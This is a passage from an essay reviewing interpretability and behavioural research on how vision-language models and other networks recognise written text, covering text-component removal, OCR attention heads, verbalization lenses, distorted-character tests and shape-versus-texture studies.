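The painting might have left traces that the components picked up. To check this, the two tried another painting program and simple blurring, and the first component still explained 71.2 and 68.4 per cent of the variance, respectively. When they painted over random areas without text, the first component explained 12.3 per cent, and removing the resulting components lowered reading accuracy by only 0.1 points. This is good evidence that the directions are related to text.

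It's less clear what removing them does to the model. The formula sets the value along each direction to zero, but an image without text might have a value of 4 there. The model is then in a state that no image would produce, with or without text, much as setting unit 1 to zero gave false information about the letters O, C and Q.

Some of the results look like such side effects. Removing one component in layers 16 to 20 lowered reading accuracy by 86.1 points, but removing three in the same layers lowered it by only 76.3. Removing five at layer 18 lowered it by 72.7 points, but removing five at each of layers 17, 18 and 19 lowered it by only 56.2. If the procedure removed only text, removing more components should not lead to a smaller drop in accuracy.

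### Does the design determine the depth?

The table shows the layer at which the removal hurt reading most, that layer's depth in the language model, and the loss in percentage points. Steinberg and Gal used the components from the EgoTextVQA photographs throughout, even when testing on OCRBench, which includes irregular and artistic lettering, and on the infographics of InfoVQA.

| Model | Image features enter | EgoTextVQA | OCRBench | InfoVQA |
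|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | at several layers | 18 (50%), −69.6 | 30 (83%), −30.8 | 4 (11%), −22.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | at several layers | 26 (93%), −62.4 | 26 (93%), −20.0 | 26 (93%), −72.0 |
| Phi-4 | once | 8 (25%), −44.3 | 1 (3%), −4.0 | 10 (31%), −18.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | once | 2 (6%), −75.3 | 2 (6%), −69.0 | 17 (49%), −29.0 |

On the EgoTextVQA photographs, Qwen3-VL-4B is most sensitive halfway through its layers, while Phi-4 and InternVL are most sensitive 6 to 25 per cent of the way through. Qwen3-VL-8B, which is not in the table, peaks at a similar depth to the 4B model, at layer 17 of 36. Steinberg and Gal attribute the difference to the models' design. In their view, a model that receives all image features at once has to process text immediately, while Qwen3-VL first uses its early layers to combine features from different depths of the encoder.

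The components lower accuracy on all three datasets, so the models seem to process different kinds of text partly along the same directions. But the peak layer varies widely between datasets. Qwen3-VL-2B, which has the same design as the 4B model, peaks near its final layer and has a second sensitive region in layers 8 to 15. The models also differ in training and encoders, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of design.

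InternVL's early peak may not have much to do with reading. Removing one component at layer 2 lowered its reading accuracy by 68.0 points, but its score on spatial questions also fell from 69.2 to 25.0 per cent, and its score on general questions about photographs fell from 64.0 to 42.0 per cent. With five components removed, these two scores fell to 4.0 and 6.0 per cent. Steinberg and Gal conclude that text and general vision are tightly coupled in the model's early layers.

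Steinberg and Gal's own figures suggest that layers 19 to 22 of InternVL are a better place to look than layer 2. Removing five components from these layers reduced reading accuracy by 73.2 points, while the scores for counting, spatial questions and general questions each changed by less than 4 points. Steinberg and Gal treat these layers as a control, but the damage there is much more specific to reading than at layer 2. InternVL may therefore depend on its middle layers for text much as Qwen3-VL-4B does, and I think this seriously weakens the case that a model's design determines the depth at which seen text becomes language.

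### Why did some models count better?

Removing the text components sometimes improved counting. In Qwen3-VL-4B, removing three components in layers 16 to 20 raised accuracy on a counting test from 91.4 to 98.3 per cent. Removing five in layers 17 to 19 raised counting accuracy by 4.3 points and accuracy on general questions by 1 point, but lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 2 points. Steinberg and Gal suspect that reading and counting compete for space in the residual stream.

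The best settings in three other models also improved counting, by 2.9 to 5.6 points, but lowered accuracy on general questions by 6 to 14 points. The result also depends heavily on the exact intervention. Removing five components in layers 17 to 20 of the 4B model lowered counting by 18.5 points, while the version that covered one layer fewer raised it by 4.3. Results for some other settings differ between the two tables that report them. For example, removing five components at layer 19 improves counting by 4.8 points in one table and by 0.2 in the other.

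Another experiment on the 4B model turned off 93 of its 720 attention heads, all of which attended more to text than to the background. Counting improved by 5.0 points, whereas turning off 93 random heads worsened it by 6.8 points on average, which makes it more likely that the improvement is real. Turning off the text-attending heads lowered reading by only 8.2 points, so the model doesn't seem to need to stop reading to count better.

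### When does the model need to see the text?

As the model generates text, the attention heads in each layer use stored versions of the image tokens. Shi and colleagues made pairs of images showing different words on a blank background. They replaced one image's stored tokens with the other's at a single layer, then checked whether the model's transcription changed.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, the swap changed the transcription most often at layer 22, in 92.8 per cent of cases. In most other layers it changed almost nothing. With different image pairs, swaps affected counting most around layer 12 and locating objects most at layer 18. Recognising objects depended mainly on layers 0 to 10, although later layers also had some influence. The group calls these narrow bands "vision function layers" and concludes that reading uses the deepest ones.

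The four tests used different images and different measures of change, so their peaks aren't strictly comparable. A change in the transcription also counted even if the model didn't switch to the other word. But the group found a similar order on ordinary benchmarks by removing all image tokens from the last layers of the model:

| Layers without image tokens | TextVQA (reading) | OCRBench (reading) | CVBench (spatial) | POPE (objects) |
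|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 82.8 | 82.2 | 80.8 | 86.1 |
| last 4 | 74.1 | 76.3 | 81.0 | 86.3 |
| last 8 | 15.3 | 5.5 | 80.6 | 86.2 |
| last 12 | 13.8 | 3.7 | 69.1 | 79.5 |

Without image tokens in its last eight layers, the model can still identify where things are and whether an object is in the picture, but it can barely read. Removing image tokens from the last 8 of the 32 layers in the older LLaVA-v1.5-7B reduced its reading accuracy only slightly, but removing them from the last 16 cut its TextVQA score from 47.2 to 18.1.

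Shi and colleagues describe these models as receiving the image tokens once, at the input. Under Steinberg and Gal's rule, such models should process text early, but they still need the image to read well past the halfway point.

Shi and colleagues think the order reflects increasing abstraction, with reading as the most specialised step. A simpler explanation is that a model can copy a word straight into its answer, so it can fetch the word late. To count objects, it has to fetch information about them early enough for later layers to work out the number.

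### Which heads fetch the text?

In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that retrieve text from images, which they call optical character recognition (OCR) heads. They hid short codes and sentences in long texts, turned the texts into images and asked the models to find the hidden codes and sentences. A head's OCR score is the share of answer tokens for which the head attends most strongly to a patch containing the answer. If a code has four digits and the head does this for three of them, it scores 0.75.

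A head gets credit for attending to any part of the answer, even the wrong digit, so a head that attends to the first digit throughout would score 1. The group therefore also tested the heads by masking them. The table gives Qwen2-VL-7B's scores on questions about scanned documents and about typed passages. Text-retrieval heads are those that copy words from typed text.

| Heads masked | Scanned documents | Typed passages |
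|---|---|---|
| none | 76.3 | 58.0 |
| 20 OCR heads | 59.7 | 56.8 |
| 20 text-retrieval heads | 67.1 | 36.4 |
| 20 random heads | 75.1 | 57.3 |

Masking OCR heads mainly hurt the models' reading of text in images, while masking text-retrieval heads mainly hurt their use of typed text. Baek and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of head are clearly distinct. They support this with the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of heads (the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one), which was 0.347 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 in InternVL2-8B.

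But 0.347 isn't very low. Two sets of 20 heads that shared 10 would score about the same, while two unrelated sets that each contained 5 per cent of a model's heads would score only about 0.03.

*From Retrieval to Recognition* used a stricter score, which requires a head to attend to the image patches for the token it helps to write. It found that 13 to 17 of the top 20 OCR heads in Qwen2-VL-2B were also among the top 20 heads for copying typed text. Removing OCR heads lowered the model's success rate at finding typed text from 91 per cent to between 25 and 40 per cent. The study concludes that a model transcribes a page largely with heads it also uses to copy typed words.

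Part of the disagreement may come from the number of heads removed, because 20 heads are a smaller share of a 7B model than of a 2B model. In Qwen3-VL-2B, removing the top 20 OCR heads did not affect the retrieval of typed text. Removing 27 of the heads for tables lowered it to 41 per cent, and removing 27 of those for formulas lowered it to 34 per cent, but it stayed at 97 per cent when the 27 were heads for running text. The overlap is therefore substantial but incomplete, and it differs between models and kinds of text.

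The OCR heads also change little when a general model is trained further on OCR. Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B kept 17 to 20 of their top 20 heads for each kind of content. This resembles how convolutional networks trained on words reuse object features, except that these models reuse a way of copying.

Baek and colleagues also replaced the codes with single characters and found that characters with similar shapes activated some of the same heads. Four of the top five heads for "1" were also in the top five for "i", and "9", "g" and "q" had three heads in common. The group thinks similar shapes produce similar image tokens, which activate the same heads. However, both groups of characters share two heads, so some of the heads may respond to most characters.

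### Heads that name what they look at

Like *Dyslexify*'s attention score for CLIP, these OCR scores don't show what a head copies. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* therefore ranks heads by what they write. The researchers placed English words on photographs and asked four models to transcribe them. Just before a model wrote the word, they took each head's output and applied the logit lens, a method that treats an internal vector as if it came from the model's last layer:

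LogitLens(*a*) = softmax(*W*<sub>U</sub> norm(*a*))

The function "norm" rescales the vector as the model does before its final step, and the matrix *W*<sub>U</sub> gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A head's score is the resulting probability of the correct word, averaged over images. If the correct words for two images are "bike" and "lamp", and their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the head scores 0.4.

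The high-scoring heads were mostly in late layers. When the researchers fixed the outputs of the top 10 per cent at their average values, all four models lost the ability to transcribe words. Doing the same to an equal number of random late heads harmed transcription less. This is strong evidence that the models use the selected heads for this task. The score favours late layers, though, because an earlier head may pass on the word in a form that later layers still have to convert.

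The researchers then changed which part of the image the heads attended to. Given a picture containing a bird and the word "bike", Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed "bike". When they forced the top heads to attend to the bird's wing instead, the model wrote "feathers", and when they forced them to attend to a branch, it wrote "branch". Without this intervention, the heads' attention also shifts with the task. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the two highest-scoring heads attended to a subtitle when the model was asked to transcribe text, and to a mouse when it was asked which animal the picture showed.

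So these heads seem to turn whatever they fetch into a word, whether that is writing or an object. Removing them from Qwen3-VL-2B did not affect its answers to yes-or-no questions or questions about numbers, but lowered accuracy on other questions slightly more than removing random heads did. This suggests that the model needs these heads more for naming things than for seeing them.

### A lens made from the heads

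If the heads turn image tokens into words, their weights can also be used to find out which words a token contains. A head that attends entirely to one token with the vector *a* writes *W*<sub>O</sub>*W*<sub>V</sub>*a* to the residual stream, where *W*<sub>V</sub> selects what the head copies and *W*<sub>O</sub> determines how the head writes it. The researchers added up these products for the top 10 per cent of heads, from all layers, and applied the logit lens to the result:

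*L* = Σ<sub>heads</sub> *W*<sub>O</sub>*W*<sub>V</sub>

VerbalLens(*a*) = softmax(*W*<sub>U</sub> norm(*La*))

In a simplified example without the rescaling, an image token has the vector (0, 3), and its second number stands for "bike". The vocabulary matrix uses the first number as the score for "bike" and gives "road" a score of 0. With the ordinary logit lens, both words score 0 and each gets a probability of 50 per cent, even though the vector already encodes "bike". If *L* moves the second number to the first place, the vector becomes (3, 0), and the probability of "bike" rises to *e*<sup>3</sup>/(*e*<sup>3</sup> + 1), or 95 per cent.

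With this verbalization lens, words are readable at layer 0 of the language model, as soon as the image tokens arrive from the encoder. A patch showing part of a PATHWAY sign gives "pathway", and a patch of sky gives "cloud". If a token covers only part of a printed word but gives the whole word, the encoder must have added information about the other letters. The four models' developers trained the encoder together with the rest of the model, which may have led the encoder to supply words in a form the language model can use.

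The evidence for written words at layer 0 consists of examples, while the systematic tests used objects. At layer 0 of Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-7B, the lens gave an object's name a higher probability when the object was in the picture. It located the object less precisely. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the overlap between the area it marked and the object's true area averaged 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.16 for the ordinary logit lens.

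The words used to choose the heads were also easy ones, in large type and each a single token in the model's vocabulary. The two Qwen3-VL models transcribed 89 and 93 per cent of the words on photographs but only 7 and 5 per cent on a white background. In *From Retrieval to Recognition*, Qwen3-VL-2B made very few errors when transcribing text from documents, so it can read dark print on a light page. The low scores are probably due to the particular test images or prompt, but they make it harder to generalise from this test to ordinary reading.

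To test whether the models use what the lens finds, the researchers worked backwards from a word to a direction in the image tokens. They then replaced one concept with another:

*a*′ = *a* − λ*v*<sub>old</sub> + αλ*v*<sub>new</sub>

Here λ measures how strongly the old concept is present, and α sets the strength of the new concept relative to the old one. If a token contains "ant" with a strength of 3 and α is 4, the edit subtracts 3 times the direction for "ant" and adds 12 times the direction for "iPod". After this edit, Qwen3-VL-2B described a reddish-brown iPod resting on a plant stem. This is good causal evidence that these directions affect how the model describes objects. But the edit changed the image tokens in all layers at once, so it doesn't show whether the model already uses the information at layer 0.

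### Present, needed and output

The findings on layer 0, the middle layers and the late heads can be reconciled because they measure different things. The lens tests whether a word is present in an image token in a readable form. Removing components tests whether reading depends on the information at a certain layer. The scores for late heads measure which parts of the model output the word. In Qwen3-VL-8B, words are readable at layer 0, reading suffers most from the removal at layer 17 of 36, and the heads that output the word are mostly in late layers, so the three results can't simply be due to differences between models.

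On this account, the encoder supplies the word, the image tokens carry it through the middle layers, and late heads copy it to the position where the model is writing. Removing text in the middle layers does damage because the word is lost before the late heads can copy it. The account also fits Shi and colleagues' finding that swapping the stored image tokens in most of the earlier layers has little effect, since the heads would copy the word only around layer 22.

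Shalankin provides some evidence for the middle of this path. He printed "Rate this image as N/10" on street photographs, where N was an even number from 0 to 10. In Qwen3-VL-4B, a linear probe identified the number with 98.5 per cent accuracy at layer 7 and 100 per cent at layer 14. Both layers come before those where Steinberg and Gal's removal does the most damage. The probe received one vector for the whole image, so the number could have been readable in its own patch token before layer 7. Shalankin cautions that telling six numbers apart is not the same as reading in general.

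The simple account doesn't explain why removing text in the middle layers hurts more than removing it earlier. If the image tokens carry the word from layer 0 onwards, deleting it at layer 5 should do just as much damage. A few components may capture most of the text information in the middle layers but only part of it elsewhere. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the first component's share of the variance is highest in layers 16 to 20, where removal also hurts most. The damage may therefore peak there because the text is easiest to remove, rather than because the model processes it most in those layers.

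The removal also affects the question and answer tokens, so it could disrupt the model's search for text instead of the text itself. Researchers could test this by removing the components at layer 17 and applying the verbalization lens to the image tokens in later layers. If the word were still readable there but the model could no longer transcribe it, the removal would have disrupted the search or the copying.

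The last part of the account has the best support. Removing OCR heads badly damages transcription in several models, and reading fails when the late layers can't access the image. But the top OCR heads don't carry the whole signal. *From Retrieval to Recognition* took the heads shared by OCR and text retrieval and replaced what they fetch from one character with what they fetch from another. In running text, this raised the odds of the new character relative to the original about 88-fold on average, yet Qwen2-VL-2B still wrote the original. Other heads, or information copied in earlier layers, must have preserved it.

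## Do networks compose strokes or match familiar shapes?

A correct transcription doesn't show how a model recognised the letters. The model might have built each letter from its strokes, or matched the whole shape of a letter or word to shapes common in its training images. Both methods work on ordinary print, so researchers need unusual text to tell them apart.

### What each account predicts

The Chinese characters 杏 (apricot) and 呆 (dull-witted) both consist of 木 (tree) and 口 (mouth), with the tree on top in 杏 and the mouth on top in 呆. A network that composes characters detects the parts and their arrangement, so it could learn 呆 quickly after learning 木 and 口 from other characters. It should also recognise characters that are in new fonts, cut up or printed over each other, as long as it can still detect the strokes.

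A network that matches familiar shapes would recognise letters in a new font only if they looked much like letters in the fonts it was trained on. It should fail when a letter's outline changes, even if all the parts are still there, and it should label a new character as the most similar familiar one.

A network can also do both, at different scales. It might match 木 as a single shape and compose characters from such parts, or match groups of letters and compose words from them. The word fragments that most strongly activate CORnet-Z's later units would fit such a mixture.

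Reading new fonts is a fairly weak test of whether a network composes strokes. Agrawal and Dehaene's network read words well in unfamiliar fonts, but a Calibri b looks much like an Arial b, so shape matching with some tolerance might do as well. Vision-language models' poor descriptions of fonts are also weak evidence, because a model that reads well in any font may have learned to ignore font style. In *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), the best model answered 66.7 per cent of questions about typography correctly, and most models called 67 to 80 per cent of all samples "regular", whatever their true style.

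### Cut characters and overlaid words

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, changed the outlines much more drastically. They took 100 four-character Chinese idioms, cut the characters in half horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and joined halves of different characters. They also took 100 eight-letter English words, such as "hardware", and printed the second half in green over the first half in red. Ten people, each tested in their native language, read everything correctly.

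The group tested nine vision-language models on the same images. For the idioms, they used three prompts, two of which explained that each character combined parts of two others. The table gives each model's best result across prompts.

| | Idioms exactly right | Average similarity to the idiom |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5 | 5.0% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.0% | 11.0% |
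| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Two LLaVA models | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The similarity score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the answer and the idiom. A four-character answer with one correct character scores 2/8, or 25 per cent. Qwen2-VL-7B therefore got about one character in four right on average, but never a whole idiom.

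GPT-5 had the best result on the English words, at 20 per cent. The models had much more trouble with some words than others, although people noticed no such difference. No model recognised "hardware", but the models read "keyboard" correctly in 55.6 per cent of attempts.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models lack a sense of how written symbols are put together, but the test doesn't support this well. A network that composed strokes perfectly would identify a joined character as half of one character next to half of another. To find the idiom, it would then have to complete both halves and search for a saying that fits, which is more like solving a puzzle than recognising a character. Shape matching might have an advantage here, since half of each familiar shape is still in the image.

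The procedure also has problems. The paper describes the models as nearly perfect on clean text but gives no scores for clean versions of its own stimuli. The LLaVA models score so low that they may hardly be able to read Chinese. For the English words, the prompts included an instruction to answer without thinking, and the more detailed prompt wrongly described the overlaid halves as "diagonally fused".

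### Two texts in one image

A search found no repeat of this test on models released in 2026, but a similar test from September 2026 shows the problem persists. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 images that each contain two texts. Thin, sharp lines form the letters of one text, and soft shading in the same place forms the letters of the other. Ten people and six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, tried to read both. The table gives the share of texts they read without error. The models' results are for a prompt that explained the two layers and how to look for each.

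| | Sharp text, 512 × 512 pixels | Shaded text, 512 × 512 | Sharp text, 64 × 64 | Shaded text, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Models | 94.0–99.7% | 0–1.0% | 0% | 95.0–100% |

Shrinking an image from 512 to 64 pixels a side turns each block of 8 × 8 pixels into one. Simple averaging then erases sharp letters but keeps broad shading. A black line one pixel wide that crosses a white block covers 8 of its 64 pixels, so the averaged pixel is only 12.5 per cent darker than the paper.

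The models could therefore recognise the shaded letters, whether by composing them or by matching their shapes, but they failed when the sharp lines were also present. This suggests that the models relied mostly on fine detail in the image, which would cause trouble under either account. The same may have happened with the red and green words, where the strokes of one half cut across the letters of the other. İncidelen and colleagues did not test the shaded text alone at the larger size, though, so the models might also have trouble with large, soft letters. None of the six was its company's flagship model, and it is unknown whether a more capable one would do better.

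ASCII art, which forms large letters from small typed symbols, poses a similar problem because the small symbols have strokes of their own. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) used it to draw random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits, so the models could not guess words. On images of these strings, Gemini 3 Flash Preview did best, with an average character similarity of 55.5 per cent, and GPT-5.2 came second with 28.2 per cent.

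Older OCR programs, which don't contain a large language model, fail on altered text too. *AIRRI* (2026) changes documents in ways that should leave them readable for people but not for machines. The share of characters that Tesseract got wrong rose from 2.3 to 100 per cent on one set of documents, but only from 1.0 to 38.8 per cent on another. GOT-OCR2, a newer model, showed the opposite pattern. Its share rose from 30.7 to 48.1 per cent on the first set and from 0.8 to 90.4 per cent on the second. Because results differ so much between documents, it is risky to infer how a network reads from a single kind of distortion.

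### Tilting a stroke

Haraguchi (2026), in *Shape vs. Context*, changed something much smaller. The Japanese characters ソ (so) and ン (n) look almost the same and differ mainly in the angle of their strokes. Haraguchi trained a network to encode character images as lists of 32 numbers and to draw images from such lists. Mixing the two characters' lists,

*z* = (1 − α)*z*<sub>so</sub> + α*z*<sub>n</sub>

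gave 15 images that change gradually from so (α = 0) to n (α = 1), in each of ten fonts.

As α rose and the image came to look more like *n*, the share of people who saw *n* rose smoothly to nearly 100 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the same trend but levelled off at a lower share. GPT-5.1 also chose *n* more often at first, but shifted back towards *so* at α = 1, where the image looks most like *n*. If the models composed these characters from reliable stroke detectors, the clearest images should be the easiest. But the network drew even the images at the two ends of the range, rather than taking them from a font, and they may have small flaws that affect the models more than people.

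Haraguchi then placed an ambiguous character inside words. When the character was shown alone at α = 0.429, people were split about evenly between so and n, Gemini chose n in about 40 per cent of attempts, and GPT never chose it in ten attempts. When the same shape stood where a word such as ワイン (wine) needs an n, both models mostly chose n, so the surrounding word changed GPT's usual answer.

But the change wasn't always towards the correct word. In words that needed a so, GPT leaned slightly towards n, which it had never chosen for the character alone. Its answers became more like people's when the word also contained a clear so or n elsewhere, so GPT may have compared the ambiguous character with its neighbours as well as using its knowledge of words. Haraguchi suggests testing this with made-up words, which can contain the same neighbours but have no meaning.

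### How much of the reading is guessing?

A model that knows which words are likely can produce a correct transcription without recognising every letter. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, tested this by swapping letters in Ancient Greek and Arabic text and printing the result cleanly. They compared the character error rates of five vision-language models and two traditional OCR programs, Tesseract and Kraken. This rate is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct a transcription, divided by the length of the text. If a model reads ROBTO as ROBOT, two of the five characters must be replaced, so the error rate is 40 per cent.

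The largest changes raised the vision-language models' median error rate by 12.6 to 42.5 percentage points in Greek and by 10.6 to 26.2 in Arabic. For the traditional programs, the increase was only 2.8 to 6.1 points in Greek and 2.5 to 5.7 in Arabic. Neither type of system was consistently more accurate on ordinary scans, so lower overall accuracy doesn't explain the vision-language models' larger increases. Changing the order of whole words raised the error rate by at most 1.7 points for any system.

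In Greek, each swapped letter keeps its usual shape. A model that recognised letters one at a time should therefore read the altered text about as well as before, whether it composed the letters from strokes or matched their shapes. The models seem to rely on familiar sequences of letters. They may be guessing likely words, but Karamolegkou and colleagues point out that the models could instead be less able to process unfamiliar sequences. In Arabic, a letter's form depends on its neighbours, so swapping letters also changes some strokes. The group found that these changes did not consistently explain the errors.

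To test whether the models were guessing, the group examined errors on real Greek pages and compared the probability each model gave its answer with and without the image. When olmOCR-2-7B replaced a word with a different real word, its answer depended less on the image than when it confused letters that look alike, as one would expect from guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, and Qwen3-VL-2B showed no clear difference. Word expectations therefore account for some apparent reading, but not in the same way in every model.

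### New characters from known parts

A network that only matched whole characters could not recognise one that was missing from its training data. Chinese is a good test, because thousands of characters consist of a much smaller number of parts, called radicals. In *Zero-Shot Chinese Character Recognition via Global-Local Dual-Branch Alignment and Hierarchical Inference*, Cao, Xu and Diao (2026) trained a network, GL-HPN, on images of handwritten characters paired with descriptions of each character's parts and layout. For 杏, the description is "one above the other, 木, 口". As in CLIP, training brings each image's vector closer to that of its description.

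The group then tested the network on 1,000 other characters. For each image, the network had to pick the right description from those of all 3,755 common characters. Guessing at random would be right 0.03 per cent of the time. The table compares the network's accuracy with that of two older methods, DenseRAN from 2018 and CCR-CLIP from 2023.

| Characters in training | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,755 |
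|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseRAN | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.7% | 19.5% | 30.7% |
| CCR-CLIP | 21.8% | 43.0% | 55.9% | 63.0% | 73.0% |
| GL-HPN | 36.2% | 57.4% | 68.8% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

After training on only 500 characters, GL-HPN's first, rougher search placed the right character among its top ten candidates 63.9 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that networks can recognise new combinations of known parts.

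The network narrows down its candidates by comparing parts of the image with the radicals in each description:

*S* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>n</sub> max<sub>i</sub>(*v*<sub>n</sub> · *t*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *v*<sub>n</sub> is the vector for one of the *N* regions of the image and *t*<sub>i</sub> is the vector for a radical. Suppose that the upper half of 杏 matches 木 with a strength of 0.9 and the lower half matches 口 with 0.8, so *S* is 0.85. Swapping the halves gives 呆, and *S* is still 0.85. *S* can distinguish the two characters only if the encoders have mixed information about the layout into the vectors for the parts. Otherwise the network has to rely on its other comparison, between a single vector for the whole image and one for the whole description, including the layout.

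Cao and colleagues gave the network the decomposition of every character, so the result doesn't show that a network would discover the parts by itself. The result also concerns radicals, not strokes, so GL-HPN could be matching 木 as a familiar shape and composing only when it combines radicals.

Other methods try to break characters down into strokes. According to *CoLa* (2025), these methods have to handle different characters that share the same sequence of strokes. For example, 土 (earth) and 士 (scholar) both consist of a horizontal stroke, a vertical one and another horizontal one, and differ only in which horizontal stroke is longer. A list of strokes is not enough to tell them apart, just as it is not enough for b and d.

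### Texture, local shape and arrangement

Even before these tests, researchers doubted whether image networks register how parts are arranged. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified these images by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape. Many researchers concluded that such networks have a texture bias. If so, they might also recognise print by its texture rather than its letters.

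Later work has weakened this conclusion. The original test measured the shape bias as

*n*<sub>shape</sub> / (*n*<sub>shape</sub> + *n*<sub>texture</sub>)

where the two numbers count the answers that correctly name the shape and the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures right has the same bias, 0.8, as one that gets 80 and 20 per cent right. They also found that people often disagreed about which texture the mixed images showed.

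Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time instead. They smoothed away fine texture, or cut the image into a 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 grid of squares and shuffled them. The larger squares, about 75 pixels wide, keep many parts of an object intact, while the smaller ones, about 37 pixels wide, break up the parts too. The table shows what share of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

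| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffled | 6 × 6 shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| Vision transformer | 92.1% | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

The basic ResNet-50's performance fell most when the researchers broke up local shapes in the images, not when they removed texture. Modern training made the same architecture much more robust, and CLIP was nearly as robust as people. The researchers mainly chose images that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, which may have helped the networks. Shuffling also adds artificial edges. Still, the results are good evidence against a fixed texture bias.

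An object is often recognisable from its parts in any order, as a wheel suggests a car wherever it appears in the picture. Letters such as b and d, however, have the same parts and differ only in how those parts are arranged. Training a network on objects may therefore produce good detectors for parts but give it little reason to register their arrangement.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, directly tested models' sensitivity to arrangement, using pairs of images made from the same 16 squares in different orders. One order might show a wolf and the other an elephant. Telling them apart is much like telling b from d. A model scored a point only if it named both pictures in a pair correctly. With nine categories, guessing would achieve this about 1 per cent of the time.

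A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 23.6 per cent, and SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images and captions, scored 77.8 per cent, although both were about equally accurate on ImageNet. Training methods that raise the shape bias in Geirhos's test brought little or no improvement. The group also restricted attention between patches in the middle layers of DINOv2, which had scored 61.1 per cent. The score fell sharply when patches could attend only to others up to two steps away, but hardly changed when they could attend only to those further away. This is causal evidence that a transformer can recognise an object by combining distant parts.

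### People aren't pure composers either

Human readers may also rely on the familiar look of a word. In *The Impact of Visual Segmentation on Lexical Word Recognition*, Termuende, Larson and Nacenta (2025) marked the syllables or sounds in words and asked 192 people to decide whether each string of letters was a real word. Every kind of mark slowed people down, from 33 milliseconds for alternating colours to 71 for lines that connected the letters. The marks should have helped anyone who builds a word from such parts, so the result fits the idea that people use a word's familiar appearance, though the marks may also have been distracting.

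Perfect accuracy can hide such difficulties. *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025) hid half of each word while people read English or Chinese. They read more slowly when they saw only the upper halves, and slower still with only the lower halves. In Chinese, seeing only the upper halves slowed them by about 38 milliseconds, and seeing only the lower halves added another 13. Zhang and colleagues report that people read the cut characters correctly, but not how long they took, so people too may have had to puzzle out the idioms.

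### Which experiment would decide?

One could test existing models on real words and random strings, each clean and distorted, at several resolutions. If the models default to likely words, they should do much worse on distorted random strings than on distorted words, and many of their errors should be real words. If fine detail interferes with recognition, changing the resolution should help, as it did with the shaded text. If the models' training included too little distorted text, some training on distorted versions of other words should close most of the gap.

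This still wouldn't show whether a network composes characters. Invented characters would test that better. Suppose there are 20 parts, each made of a few strokes, and every character consists of two different parts side by side. This gives 20 × 19 = 380 characters, or 190 pairs that differ only in which part is on the left. A network could learn to name one character from each pair, chosen so that every part appears about equally often on both sides. Each character would have its own arbitrary label, so no label would identify a part.

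The researchers would then show the network a single example of each of the other 190 characters and ask it to find the same character drawn in a different style. The wrong answers would include the character with the same two parts in reverse order. A network that composes characters from their parts should recognise the new ones almost as well as those it trained on, while one that matches whole shapes should do clearly worse. It couldn't use expectations about words to help, because the test contains no words.

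If the network passed, ablating its stroke detectors, as suggested for InceptionV1, could show whether it composes each part from strokes or recognises the part as a single shape.
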